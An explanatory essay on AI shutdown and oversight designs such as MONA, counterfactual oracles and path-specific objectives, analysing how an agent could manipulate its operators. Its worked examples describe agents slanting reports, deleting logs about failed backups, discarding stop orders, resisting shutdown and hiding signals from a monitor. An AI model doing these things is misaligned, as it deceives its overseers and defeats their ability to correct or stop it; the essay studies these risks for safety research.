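An agent can also distort ratings without changing anyone's beliefs about the world. In another of Kumar and colleagues' examples, a personal assistant magnifies its user's screen, which makes parts of a satisfaction survey harder to notice. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts a 2017 case in which an agent trained on human feedback to grasp objects exploited a weakness in the evaluators' perception.

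Decoupling can even make accurate ratings harder to give. People rating an action that the agent carried out can see what followed, but Uesato and colleagues point out that people rating a query have to imagine what would have happened. For a server agent, they have to predict how a repair that nobody made would have affected a system they know mostly through the agent's reports.

### Approval with a short horizon

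Later work kept the short horizon and far-sighted ratings of decoupled approval but dropped the separate query. In *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) train an agent on each action's immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful that action will be later. The agent gets no credit for rewards it receives after later actions, so training won't teach it to prepare a trick now that earns reward next week, unless the preparation itself looks good to the overseer.

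Farquhar and colleagues prove that such an agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards when it chooses an action. It does have an incentive to control the approval it gets for that action, which they say includes making a human rater think the action will turn out well. For the server agent, the short horizon removes any reason to stay on for later rewards or to spend months winning the operators' trust, but the agent still has a reason to make tonight's report look good.

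One of their experiments involves this kind of slanted writing. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, reviewed synthetic loan applications. It first rewrote each one without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

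With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to signal an applicant's nationality through the tone of its summaries. For example, it described a Welsh applicant's finances favorably and an English applicant's identical finances with concern. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality almost never flagged these summaries. With MONA, the model made roughly the best decisions possible without knowing the nationality, and changing the nationality on the application didn't change its decisions.

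The researchers then had a separate, fixed model make the loan decision and used the result as the approval for the summary. They still trained the writer with a short horizon, but it again learned to slant its summaries, and the fixed model's decisions came to depend on nationality. This experiment is the closest of these to the operators' situation, because the writer learned to steer another model's decision through its choice of tone. It learned to do this because its approval depended on what that model decided.

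Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on what happens when the agent carries it out. They rank ways of constructing approval by how fully each meets this condition. One of the safest is for overseers to predict how they would finish the task themselves and approve an action only if it would help, but this also limits the agent most. Delegating the prediction to a market is riskier, because traders might see that a slanted summary will earn a high reward and bid accordingly, without telling the overseer about the slant.

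A careful human rater might make a similar mistake. Filan (2025) raised this objection, which he credits to the researcher Richard Ngo, with MONA co-author David Lindner. Suppose an AI has written the first paragraph of a book. A rater imagines the finished book, expects to enjoy it, and approves, without realizing that it will be propaganda. Lindner agreed that a harmful long-term plan could in principle score best under MONA, but thought training was much less likely to find one, because the plan's early steps would usually look strange to the rater.

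Filan and Lindner agreed that the danger is greatest when a rater can foresee a good-looking outcome but not the bad means of reaching it. Raters who foresee neither have no reason to approve the plan, and raters who foresee both will reject it. Operators could easily be in this position. If the server agent proposes a new report format, they may correctly predict fewer alarms and complaints without realizing that the format causes this by hiding minor faults.

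MONA also doesn't address tricks that take only one step. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, in which a chatbot tells users what they want to hear. Lindner argues that such tricks are easier to detect and prevent because the agent has fewer opportunities within one step. That is plausible for code, where developers can inspect the program. But a single report can change a shutdown decision, and it may omit or misstate a fact that the operators have no other way to learn.

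*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), a follow-up by an independent researcher, tested imperfect approval in one of the original environments. In this small grid, an agent should push one box into a hole but can cheat by blocking a camera and scoring with two. In the original data, agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning cheated in 91.5% of cases, and those trained with MONA and perfect approval never did. Heath replaced the perfect approval with a model trained to predict good and bad behavior. The best resulting agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval.

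This is weak evidence that imperfect approval is safe. Heath trained these agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and ran most settings only once. He points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat.

### Ratings in training and decisions in deployment

Decoupled approval and MONA both shape what an agent learns in training, whereas operators usually decide on a shutdown after the agent has started work. A rater can judge an action that the agent never took, but operators have to judge the actions it did take, because those caused the outage or the complaint. If they judged the agent by a randomly sampled alternative action, they might stop an agent that had done nothing wrong or leave a dangerous one running.

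Decoupling can still keep the operators' decisions from teaching the agent to avoid shutdown. Suppose training continues while the agent works, and developers subtract 3 points from the current rating whenever the operators stop it. As before, the operators stop it half the time after an honest report and 10% of the time after a slanted one. An honest report deserves a rating of 1 and a slanted one deserves 0. In ordinary approval training, honest reports average 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and slanted ones average 0 − 0.3 = −0.3, so the agent learns to slant its reports.

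With decoupled approval, the penalty depends on the report the agent sent, not on the one people rated. Both queries lose the same amount on average, so honesty still scores 1 point more. The operators can therefore stop the agent as often as they like without training it to prevent shutdowns. MONA has no separate query, so its developers would have to leave the shutdown out of the rating.

This protects the operators' decision only from a motive that the shutdown penalty would otherwise give the agent. If slanted reports get better ratings for another reason, such as being pleasant to read, the agent will still learn to write them, and they will still mislead the operators.

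Decoupled approval also doesn't guarantee what the agent does once training ends. Uesato and colleagues leave open whether an agent can have a motive to tamper in deployment even if good safeguards prevented tampering in training. Farquhar and colleagues note that MONA only stops reinforcement learning from encouraging multi-step tricks, and that a model might still pursue them for other reasons. A model that learned to write whatever its raters approved of might do the same for the operators, who are also people reading its reports.

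MONA's rule about outcomes can't carry over to deployment either. Its raters should ignore what the agent's action led to, because the agent could otherwise earn approval by producing outcomes that only look good. Operators need to see outcomes because they are the best evidence that something has gone wrong, so the agent can still mislead them by making its results look better than they are.

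## Can an agent obey the decision operators would have made without its influence?

An agent that obeys its operators' actual decision can gain by changing what they see before they decide. It has nothing to gain from this if it instead obeys the decision they would have made without its influence. Two designs use this idea. A counterfactual oracle predicts what will happen if nobody reads its prediction. A counterfactual reward function makes an acting agent follow the instructions people would have given if a fixed, harmless policy had been running in its place.

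### Rewarding only the answers that nobody reads

A system that only answers questions can still change the world through its answers. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a respected system that predicts a company's bankruptcy. The prediction makes investors lose confidence, the company fails, and the system earns its full reward for accuracy.

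Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed the counterfactual oracle to remove this motive. Each time the oracle answers, there is a small random chance of an "erasure event", in which nobody ever sees the answer. An automatic system then waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of 0 and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer:

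```
reward = S(F, o)    if an erasure happens
reward = 0          otherwise
```

Here F is the quantity the question is about, o is the oracle's answer, and S is a proper scoring rule, which gives the highest average score when the answer equals the expected value of F. An example is −(F − o)². If a company's profit is equally likely to be 4 or 8, answering 6, the expected value, scores −4 on average, while answering 8 scores −8.

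The oracle is scored only when its answer is erased, so its best answer is the expected value of F given an erasure. Nobody reads an erased answer, so it can't affect F. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues point out that whenever this oracle has an incentive to influence the world, it lacks the ability to do so.

The oracle must also be unable to predict erasures. If it could, it would have no reason to answer accurately when people were going to read the answer. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) discusses a related method, in which a model predicts a world where people use a random number to decide whether to look at its output. The paper warns that this works only if the number is truly random, which observations alone can't guarantee.

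Armstrong and O'Rourke tested their design by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When the forecast was erased, the companies earned 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. A published forecast partly confirmed itself, because the company then earned 70% of what it would have earned anyway, plus 60% of the forecast. For a company that would have earned 6, this gives:

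```
Announce 6:       0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6    = 7.8
Announce 7.8:     0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 7.8  = 8.88
Announce 10.5:    0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5
```

The network learned only from erased forecasts, and its error fell to zero on those but not on published ones, because it kept announcing a profit of 6 and the company then earned 7.8. The only forecast that comes true when announced is 10.5, so an oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecasts would do best to announce 10.5, which would raise the company's profit by 4.5.

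Heitzig (2026) objects in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* that the counterfactual answer describes the wrong world, since people who ask a question intend to read the answer. This objection is good for an investor, who needs to know about the 7.8, but weaker for shutdown, where operators want to know what they would decide without the system's influence.

Heitzig is concerned that a question can have several answers that would each come true if announced. Suppose operators ask how likely they are to stop an agent this week. A forecast of 10% might reassure them enough to make the probability 10%, while a forecast of 90% might alarm them enough to raise it to 90%. A system rewarded for accuracy could give either answer, and its choice would largely determine whether the agent kept running.

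Heitzig would remove the choice by having the oracle report a range set by a fixed rule. Under fairly mild conditions, the range runs from the outcome if there were no forecast to the self-confirming forecast that repeated announcements would approach. For the company above, the range is 6 to 10.5. For the shutdown question, it could be too wide to help the operators much.

### Asking about the shutdown decision

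Suppose that each week an oracle predicts whether the operators would stop the server agent if they investigated fully without seeing the oracle's answer. In 1% of weeks, chosen at random, a device locks the answer away. The operators then inspect the servers, read the raw logs, talk to customers and decide whether to stop the agent. An automatic system scores the answer against that decision, counting "stop" as 1 and "continue" as 0. In the other 99% of weeks, the operators read the answer.

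Suppose the oracle can tell that the backups have failed and that a full investigation would lead the operators to stop the agent 70% of the time. If the answer is erased, answering 70% loses 0.21 points on average, while answering a reassuring 10% loses 0.57. The oracle therefore answers 70%, and in an ordinary week the operators learn that a full investigation would probably change their minds.

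The answer can also be a single number, which leaves little room for persuasion. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose a separate "low-bandwidth" oracle that chooses from a short list of safe answers and is rewarded even though people read its choice. Limiting the answers wouldn't be enough here, because forecasting a shutdown may well make it likely, and they warn that questions with this effect are the worst ones for such an oracle. Erasures remove the oracle's incentive to exploit the effect.

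*Human in the counterfactual loop* describes a similar arrangement for systems that need human feedback. The system consults people with a small probability, such as 0.001%, and otherwise acts on a prediction of what they would have said. Because consultations are rare, each one can take a long time and involve many people, in principle even a whole democracy. A shutdown decision, for example, could go to a panel of outside engineers with a month to investigate.

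But that probability suits a system that asks for feedback millions of times. At one question a week, the operators would be consulted about once every 1,900 years. An erasure rate of 1% gives one scored answer every 100 weeks on average, so collecting 30 would take about 57 years. Raising the rate to 10% gives one every 10 weeks, but the operators then have to carry out about five full investigations a year.

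Some of this work can be shared. Armstrong and O'Rourke allow several questions in one erasure event, so one investigation could also score forecasts about the backups, the security checks and the customers' complaints. A company with 100 similar agents would get about one scored answer a week at a 1% rate, though it would still have to run about 52 investigations a year.

Training on a small, randomly chosen share of cases is fairly common in machine learning. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* equates counterfactual oracles with this practice. It links the idea to a post by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, which recommends labelling a small fraction of cases when labelling all of them by hand is impractical. For shutdown, each label is the decision operators reach after a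 full investigation, so it takes an unusual amount of work to produce.

If the operators save money by investigating carelessly, the oracle's answers become less useful, because it predicts what they actually do. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is useful only if people actually test the treatment whenever an erasure occurs. If the operators only glance at a dashboard in erased weeks, the oracle will learn to predict the result of a glance. And if a serious investigation misses half of all dangerous faults, an oracle that can detect such a fault will still report only a 50% chance of shutdown.

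Operators also can't replace the missing answer with one from another oracle. Armstrong and O'Rourke explain that the first oracle may expect this and predict what people will do after reading the second oracle's answer, so its prediction would still depend on an oracle's influence. *Conditioning Predictive Models* similarly recommends that the imagined world contain no other predictive AI models, or that people there ignore them. That would be difficult for operators who rely on AI tools to read their logs.

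Holtman confines the erasures to the oracle's planning, so no real answer has to be erased. The oracle chooses the answer that would be most accurate in a model of the world where people see a blank screen, and then shows that answer to real people. But it never observes how anyone behaves after seeing a blank screen. Holtman suggests that it could learn this from occasions when people received the answer to an unrelated question, which told them as little as a blank screen would.

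For the server agent, these would be weeks when the operators decided whether to stop it after reading only, say, a forecast of disk prices. If they read a shutdown forecast every week, there would be no such weeks to learn from, and no regular investigations to show whether the oracle was right about what an investigation would find.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes a more recent design that trains a "Predictor" to estimate the probability of a statement given the evidence. A separate deployment layer decides whether to release an answer, withhold it or check it first. According to Heitzig, no training signal depends on the consequences of the Predictor's answers. This could make erasures unnecessary for removing the incentive to give self-fulfilling forecasts, but the Predictor would still need evidence about what operators decide after a full investigation.

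### Influence outside the answer

Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the oracle can affect the world only through its answers. The server agent also repairs machines, writes logs, sends alerts and replies to customers, and it can still influence the operators through these actions when one answer is hidden.

Suppose the agent deletes the log entries that record the failed backups. Investigators would now stop it only 10% of the time, so the best forecast falls from 70% to 10%. The forecast the operators receive is accurate, because a full investigation would miss the problem, but it predicts a decision that the agent has already corrupted.

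If the same system ran the servers and made the forecast, it would have a new incentive to make the operators' decision more predictable, because nearly certain decisions are easier to forecast. When the operators are equally likely to stop the agent or let it continue, even the best forecast loses 0.25 points on average. If the agent hides enough evidence to reduce the chance of shutdown to 2%, the best forecast loses only about 0.02. Making shutdown 98% likely would reduce the loss by the same amount.

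The agent can't tell which weeks will count, so it would have to manage the evidence every week for a 1% chance of gaining 0.23 points. That is a weak motive, but deleting a few log entries may take almost no effort. Designers can remove the motive by giving the forecast to a separate system with no other way to act, but the server agent then needs some other reason to leave the evidence alone.

### Following the instructions a safe policy would have received

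A counterfactual reward function applies the same idea to a system that acts. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with an envelope. If people tell an agent to maximize the reward written in an envelope an hour ago, it can't change what the envelope said. If they tell it to maximize the reward that will be in the envelope in an hour, it can write its own. If they tell it to maximize the reward that would have been there in an hour had they never turned it on, it again gains nothing by writing its own.

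They call a learning process "uninfluenceable" if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment that the agent can't change. This is stricter than keeping the probability of each reward function fixed. In one of their examples, a coin toss decides which side an agent plays at chess, and the agent is rewarded if that side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the rewards but not the sides, so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, but the agent makes the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

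Everitt and colleagues replace "had they never turned it on" with a fixed safe policy. This change matters for shutdown, because nobody orders an agent to stop if it was never running. Their agent maximizes:

```
sum over t of R(S_t; θ′_t)
```

As before, S_t is the real state of the world at step t. The new term, θ′_t, is the reward function that people would have given the agent by then if it had followed the safe policy from the start. The agent evaluates a plan in four steps:

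1. It predicts what will happen if it follows the plan, including any instructions people will give.
2. It uses these observations to infer what those people want.
3. It simulates the safe policy and works out what instructions the same people would have given.
4. It scores the real outcomes of its plan by those hypothetical instructions.

In the rocks-and-diamonds gridworld, an agent following the safe policy walks to the user and stays there. If the agent has learned how the user updates the reward function, it can work out that the user would have told it to collect diamonds, so it collects them even if the user is too far off its path to be worth visiting. Under current-reward-function optimization, an agent that ignored future updates got this correction only because the user happened to be on its path.

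Armstrong and colleagues trained agents in another gridworld, based on a child choosing a career. The agent can collect money, worth 10 points if it should become a banker, or a stethoscope, worth 1 point if it should become a doctor. It loses 0.1 points per move. It can ask its father, who is nearby, or its mother, who is farther away. The standard agent adopts the first answer it hears, and stays uncertain if it asks nobody. The counterfactual agent follows what its mother would have said if it had gone straight to her, which the researchers treat as the correct reward.

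| What the parents would say | Standard agent | Its correct reward | Counterfactual agent | Its correct reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks mother, then takes money | 9.5 | Takes money at once | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes money | −0.1 | Takes stethoscope at once | 0.9 |
| Unknown, and they may disagree | Asks father and follows his answer | 2.45 on average | Asks mother and follows her answer | 5.0 on average |
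| Unknown, but they always agree | Asks father and follows his answer | 5.2 on average | Asks father and follows his answer | 5.2 on average |

The second row is the closest to shutdown. The standard agent can predict that either parent will say "doctor", so it avoids asking and keeps its chance of being rewarded for the money. A server agent might similarly put off a review if it could predict that the review would end in a shutdown order. The counterfactual agent gains nothing by avoiding the question, because its reward depends on what the parent would have answered, whether or not it asks.

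The counterfactual agent can also prepare for some shutdowns. If the operators have scheduled maintenance for noon, they would have stopped the safe policy at noon too, so the agent will move its database in stages that it can safely interrupt.

### Orders that the agent caused

This works for maintenance because the order doesn't depend on the agent's conduct. Suppose instead that the safe policy leaves the servers' software alone and sends the operators a plain copy of the logs. On Tuesday, the real agent installs an upgrade that corrupts a customer database. On Wednesday, the operators find out and order it to stop. Under the safe policy, there would have been no upgrade to corrupt the database, so the operators would not have given the order. The agent therefore follows its hypothetical instructions for Wednesday, which are to continue, and discards the real order.

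Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a counterfactual agent may ignore an update that people would not have made under the safe policy. For shutdown, this is a very serious failure, because the agent obeys a smaller share of orders as it becomes more dangerous. Suppose that over 100 weeks the operators order two stops for maintenance and ten because of something the agent did. The agent obeys only the two maintenance orders, out of twelve. If it behaves worse and they order 50 stops because of its conduct, it obeys two out of 52.

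Soares raised a similar objection to having an agent plan as if its actions didn't affect people's wishes. Such an agent may also disregard people's wish to stop it when its own actions caused that wish.

The agent may also resist an order that it has discarded. Its score depends on real states, so it gains by keeping the operators from cutting the power or finding out about the corruption. Everitt and colleagues' proof that the agent has no motive to steer its instructions relies on the same privacy assumption as current-reward-function optimization, and fails for the same reason.

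Holtman gives an extreme example of an incentive that arises through people in this way. An agent that makes paperclips has no direct reason to protect its stop button, because it plans as if pressing the button did nothing. But it may find that it can make more paperclips by threatening people until they help. If its model predicts that threats work better when people can't reach the button, it has a reason to block their access first.

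Choosing a different safe policy doesn't solve the problem. If the safe policy only waits beside the operators, they may soon stop it for being useless. The real agent would then have to shut down even though they were pleased with its work.

Designers could instead imagine an agent that does the same work as the real one but sends plain reports. The corrupted database would then exist in the hypothetical world too, and the operators would find it and order a stop. This fixes Wednesday's mistake, but the hypothetical order now depends on the real agent's work. The agent can gain by working in ways that keep problems out of a plain report, such as choosing an upgrade whose faults don't appear in the logs.

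This dilemma seems hard to avoid. The agent discards orders that respond to any conduct the comparison leaves out, and it can use any conduct the comparison includes to influence the order. Armstrong and colleagues warn that if people can modify a learning process while the agent is running, the process is almost certainly riggable, meaning the agent can push it toward its preferred reward function. They conclude that an uninfluenceable process requires people to settle a great deal in advance. Operators need an off switch largely because they can't settle that much in advance.

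Everitt and colleagues suggest a partial remedy: let people change the learning process. If the counterfactual calculation causes trouble, the operators can replace it with a process that always returns the current reward function. The designers make the agent ignore such changes when it plans, so it has no direct motive to prevent them. The operators could then send a stopping function that the agent would follow. But they would first have to realize that the agent is discarding their orders, and the agent still gains by keeping them calm if they might also revoke its access.

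### The motive to find out

Even where its assumptions hold, the counterfactual reward function leaves the agent with a motive to gather information. The agent can't change what the operators would have ordered, but it can gain by finding out. Everitt and colleagues say this motive is often desirable because it leads the agent to learn more about its task, but they also warn that an agent might forcefully interrogate its user.

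Suppose the server agent earns 10 points for matching the hypothetical order and 0 for getting it wrong. If it assigns equal probability to "stop" and "continue", it expects 5 points whichever it chooses. Learning the answer would raise this to 10, so it would give up work worth nearly 5 points to find out. If it is already 95% sure, it expects 9.5 points and would give up at most 0.5. The incentive to find out is therefore strongest when the operators' wishes are unclear, which is also when they most need time to think.

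The agent has no reason to threaten the operators into giving a particular answer, because an answer given out of fear is poor evidence of what they would have said under the safe policy. But it may have a good reason to read their private messages, question them for hours or stage a small emergency to see how they react. All of these could change what the operators believe. An emergency meant only to reveal their standards might convince them that the servers are unreliable, or that the agent handles emergencies well.

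The agent's ability to estimate the hypothetical instructions is also limited. Everitt and colleagues say that it can learn to estimate them if the mechanisms that produce them are stable and work the same way in the real and hypothetical worlds. This is plausible for a user who always makes the same change when an agent steps on a tile. But after the server agent has run for a year, its operators may have hired different staff, sold different services and come to expect different things from it. To work out what they would have wanted after a year with the safe policy, the agent would have to predict how the company would have developed under that policy.

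The operators can't easily check that prediction either. Erasures give a counterfactual oracle real examples of the situation it has to predict, but nobody observes a year under the safe policy. Designers could run the safe policy in a few randomly chosen weeks and record what the operators ordered. That would provide some evidence, but the agent wouldn't do its normal work in those weeks, and the operators would still start each one with beliefs the agent had shaped earlier.

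## When does an agent with no motive to influence operators still change their beliefs?

All the designs so far leave the agent some reason to manage what its operators know. Suppose engineers could remove every such reason. The server agent would then be perfectly causally indifferent to the operators' decision, so it would plan as if something outside its control had already set the order. Nothing else in its score would depend on what the operators believe.

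The agent still has to write a report on each plan it proposes. A candid report earns it 1.0 on its task. A smooth report, which skips the awkward details, earns 1.1 because it takes less effort to write. The agent therefore writes the smooth one.

Half of the agent's plans are harmful and half are good. If the operators let the agent continue, they lose 6 points on a harmful plan and gain 2 on a good one. If they stop it, they get 0. Candid reports let the operators stop every harmful plan, so the operators average 0.5 × 2 = 1 point. Smooth reports hide half of the harmful plans, or a quarter of all plans, so the average falls to 0.5 × 2 − 0.25 × 6 = −0.5, which is worse than the 0 the operators would get by stopping the agent every time without reading anything.

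The agent chooses whichever report earns it more, however small the difference. If the smooth report earned 1.001, a thousandth of a point more than the candid one, the agent would still choose it, and the operators would still lose 1.5 points on average. If the candid report earned a thousandth of a point more, the agent would choose that one instead, and the operators would benefit only by luck.

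Knowing about the problem helps the operators only a little. When nothing wrong appears in a smooth report, the plan is harmful one time in three, so letting it continue is worth (2 + 2 − 6)/3, or about −0.67. Operators who understood this would no longer be fooled, but they would stop every plan, including the good ones, and get 0.

### Influence that earns the agent nothing

Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, give an exact test for whether an agent gains by influencing something. They take the agent's best policy and imagine that one variable, X, had the value it would have had if the agent had made some other decision, d, while everything else stayed as it was. The agent has a "control incentive" on X if, for every optimal policy, there is some situation and some d where the swap changes its expected score:

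```
E[U, with X as it would be under d]  ≠  E[U]
```

The server agent has no such incentive to influence the operators' beliefs. It writes a smooth report and scores 1.1, and it would still score 1.1 if the operators had the beliefs that a candid report would have given them. Yet its choice of report determines what they believe. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) uses a wider term, "impact incentive", for an agent's influence on a variable, whether that influence helps its score or is only a side effect.

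Carey also discusses a test for intent that other researchers proposed. Suppose the operators were guaranteed to be reassured whatever the agent wrote. An agent that had slanted its report to reassure them could then stop slanting it. The server agent would go on writing smooth reports, because they would still save it effort.

Carey and Everitt's counterexample to utility and causal indifference has the same structure. The agent gains from the manipulative act itself, and the missed shutdowns are a by-product, even though the word "manipulate" suggests a purpose. The operator is equally likely to want the agent stopped or left running, and gets −4 whenever they want a shutdown but fail to request it. Their average outcome is −1/4. The result holds for any positive values of the two constants in the agent's rewards.

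### Planning with the operators' beliefs held at a default

Causal indifference blocks the agent's influence on only the shutdown order. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes a general method that lets designers block whichever causal paths they choose. The paper applies this method to "delicate state", a part of the world that is both subtle, meaning designers find it hard to write a reward for it, and manipulable, meaning deliberate action can easily make it worse.

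Operators' beliefs are clearly manipulable. They are also subtle, because designers may decide not to reward an agent for something that others use to judge it, a reason Farquhar and colleagues call structural. Another of their reasons, that there may be no proper ranking of the possible states, fits political opinions better than beliefs about servers, since a belief that the backups work is either true or false and operators would rather believe what is true.

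With the operators' beliefs as the delicate state, the method has four steps:

1. The designers choose a default action, such as sending a plain copy of the logs.
2. The agent predicts what the operators would believe after the default action.
3. For each action it might take, the agent predicts the effects on everything else, such as the servers and the customers, but gives the operators the beliefs from step 2.
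4. It takes the action with the highest score.

In symbols, the score of an action a is:

```
score(a) = E[U | the agent does a, then follows π; Z = Z(ā)]
```

U is the total reward, π is the policy the agent expects to follow afterwards, and Z(ā) is what the operators would have believed after the default action, ā. On a causal diagram, using Z(ā) in place of the operators' actual beliefs removes the arrows from the agent's action and its effects to those beliefs, but keeps the arrows leading out of the beliefs. The agent can still plan around how operators react to beliefs it hasn't caused.

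The path-specific objective removes a motive that remained under current-reward-function optimization. In that case, operators who decided to stop the agent also revoked its database access. Reassuring them scored 9 points and honesty 7.5, because reassurance made them less likely to revoke it. Suppose a plain copy of the logs would lead them to stop the agent half the time. Under the path-specific objective, the agent uses that 50% probability to score both reports. Honesty still scores 7.5, but reassurance now scores 3.5 + 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 1 = 7, so the agent is honest. The same calculation applies to its budget, its customers and anything else it could lose if the operators grew worried.

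Designers can set the default beliefs in three ways. The "policy baseline", which Farquhar and colleagues consider the most principled, simulates how the delicate state would develop if the agent followed some trusted policy. A "state baseline" applies a rule for how the state tends to change by itself. The simplest option holds the state fixed at its current value, which works if designers expect little change. If the default depends on the agent's action, even indirectly, the agent again has a motive to influence operators.

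None of these options penalizes the agent for changing the operators' beliefs. A penalty for any change would be dangerous here, because an agent that had just crashed the servers could avoid the penalty by keeping the operators from finding out.

The smooth report keeps its advantage of 0.1 under this method, because the advantage comes from saved effort and not from anyone's beliefs, which the method holds at a default.

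### Two experiments with path-specific objectives

Farquhar and colleagues first tested the method in a small game where an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path. The agent can push the person into a river, which earns nothing by itself but clears the way. The person's position is the delicate state.

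The second column below includes a penalty of 11 for barging. Farquhar and colleagues used this penalty to judge the results, but no agent received it, since the method is meant for cases where designers can't write such a penalty.

| Agent | Average score | Average score with the barging penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, with a 10% chance of a random action at each step | 1.43 | 0.9 |

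The standard agent barges and then takes the short path. The path-specific agent plans as if the person will stay put, so it gains nothing by barging and walks the long way. If a random action pushes the person into the river, that agent sees that the short path is clear and takes it.

Farquhar and colleagues present this flexibility as an advantage. It may be one in the ice cream example, but it is less welcome when the delicate state is a belief. Suppose a careless sentence convinces the operators that a failed backup worked. At the next step, the agent takes their mistake as given and plans around it. It has no reason to correct them, just as it would have no reason to pull the person out of the river if the game allowed it.

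The second experiment used Krueger, Maharaj and Leike's simulation of content recommendation, with 10 types of user, 10 types of article and 20 environments. A recommender earned 1 point for each click. Users who clicked became more likely to return, and all users became slightly more interested in whatever the recommender showed them. The simulation ran for 2,000 steps, and every 10 steps copies of the best recommenders replaced the worst.

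Copying the recommenders that perform best favors those that make their users more predictable. Farquhar and colleagues treated users' preferences as delicate, and their loyalty as something a recommender could fairly try to earn. They chose which recommenders to copy by how well each would have done if it had not changed anyone's preferences.

Across 100 runs, all three kinds of default slowed the drift in preferences, and the policy baseline did slightly better than the other two. The recommenders stayed about as accurate as before, loyalty changed at about the same rate, and training took less than 15% longer. But preferences still drifted, and did so somewhat even when the articles were chosen at random, because users grew more interested in anything they saw.

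Greater accuracy made the drift in users' preferences worse. An accurate recommender keeps showing people their favorite topics, which strengthens those preferences whether or not the recommender gains from the change. This happened with Krueger and colleagues' own remedy, which moves recommenders between groups of users. It slowed learning and reduced the drift at first, but it eventually made the recommenders more accurate, and preferences ended up drifting more.

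### Why trials can't supply the missing numbers

A path-specific score combines the servers as they are after the agent's action with the operators as they would have been after a different action, two situations that never occur together. Farquhar and colleagues explain that experiments alone can't identify such scores, except for effects over a single step. The difficulty arises when something the agent changes affects the score through both a blocked path and an open one.

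Suppose the agent can install an upgrade on Monday that crashes the servers half the time. If it installs nothing and sends only the plain logs, the operators find something alarming in the logs half the time. Tuesday's work is worth 10 if the servers are running and the operators are calm, and 0 otherwise.

To score the upgrade, the agent needs to know how often the servers would survive it on days when the plain logs would have left the operators calm. The upgrade scores 5 if it crashes the servers on exactly the days when the logs would have been alarming, 0 if it crashes them on exactly the other days, and 2.5 if crashes and alarming logs are unrelated. Trials can establish how often the upgrade crashes the servers and how often the plain logs alarm the operators, but they can't show which score is right, because nobody can both install the upgrade and leave it out on the same day.

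The method works in a simulation because a simulation can replay the same day with the same random numbers and a different action. To use it with real operators, designers would also need to simulate the operators and have some way to observe at least part of what they believe. Carey points to work by Carroll and colleagues on inferring users' hidden opinions, under certain assumptions, from gradual shifts in long records of their behavior. That approach suits a website with millions of clicks much better than a team that makes a few shutdown decisions a year.

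A poor estimate still removes the motive, as long as it doesn't depend on what the agent does. But the agent may plan badly. For example, if the default represents the operators as calmer than they are, the agent will be unprepared when they react to a crash.

### Are operators' beliefs stable?

Farquhar and colleagues say that removing the motive makes an agent safe only if the delicate state is also "stable", meaning that unmotivated actions are unlikely to harm it. They compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens easily if someone presses the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. Another example is a website that makes users type out a phrase before it deletes their work, which prevents accidental deletion but doesn't stop an attacker.

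Most of the designs considered so far need a stable target because they are path-specific objectives. Farquhar and colleagues show that decoupled approval, counterfactual reward functions and current-reward-function optimization all fit their path-specific framework and differ mainly in the default they use. Carey and Everitt classify causal indifference as a path-specific objective too. Farquhar and colleagues say earlier work had not acknowledged the need for a stable target.

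Buttons and reward programs usually meet this requirement. An agent that gains nothing by cutting a cable will rarely cut it by accident, and engineers can put the cable somewhere safe. Operators' beliefs are much more exposed because every report changes them, as it is meant to. This is probably the most important difference between protecting a shutdown signal and protecting the operators' decision to send it.

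Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think critically while others pull them in many directions. The server agent's operators have far fewer sources of information. If most of what they know comes from the agent's reports, little else will correct their false beliefs.

Stability is also a matter of degree. In the opening example, if the reports omit the danger in a share h of the harmful plans, the operators average 1 − 3h points. If an agent accidentally omits the danger in one harmful plan out of 20, they average 0.85 points, which is a tolerable loss. Once h exceeds one third, the operators would do better to always stop the agent than to rely on its reports.

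Accidental omissions might stay below that level if they were unrelated to the agent's score. But omitting a problem both saves effort and reassures the operators, so an agent that looks for the lowest-effort report will tend to find a reassuring one, even though it isn't trying to reassure them.

### When the score tracks the protected belief

*Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) shows how a correlation like this can make the method fail. In the paper's example, a mobile game matches a new player against a stronger opponent with an expensive weapon. The new player loses, blames the weapon and buys one. To remove the game's motive to mislead players, its designers have it predict purchases as if the player's ranking of the weapons had not changed.

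This works when the game chooses between an opponent with a plain sword and one with an equally good but flashier sword. Watching either opponent teaches the player that swords are useful. With the original ranking restored, the game predicts that the player will buy the cheaper sword whichever opponent they meet, so it gains nothing by choosing the opponent with the flashy sword.

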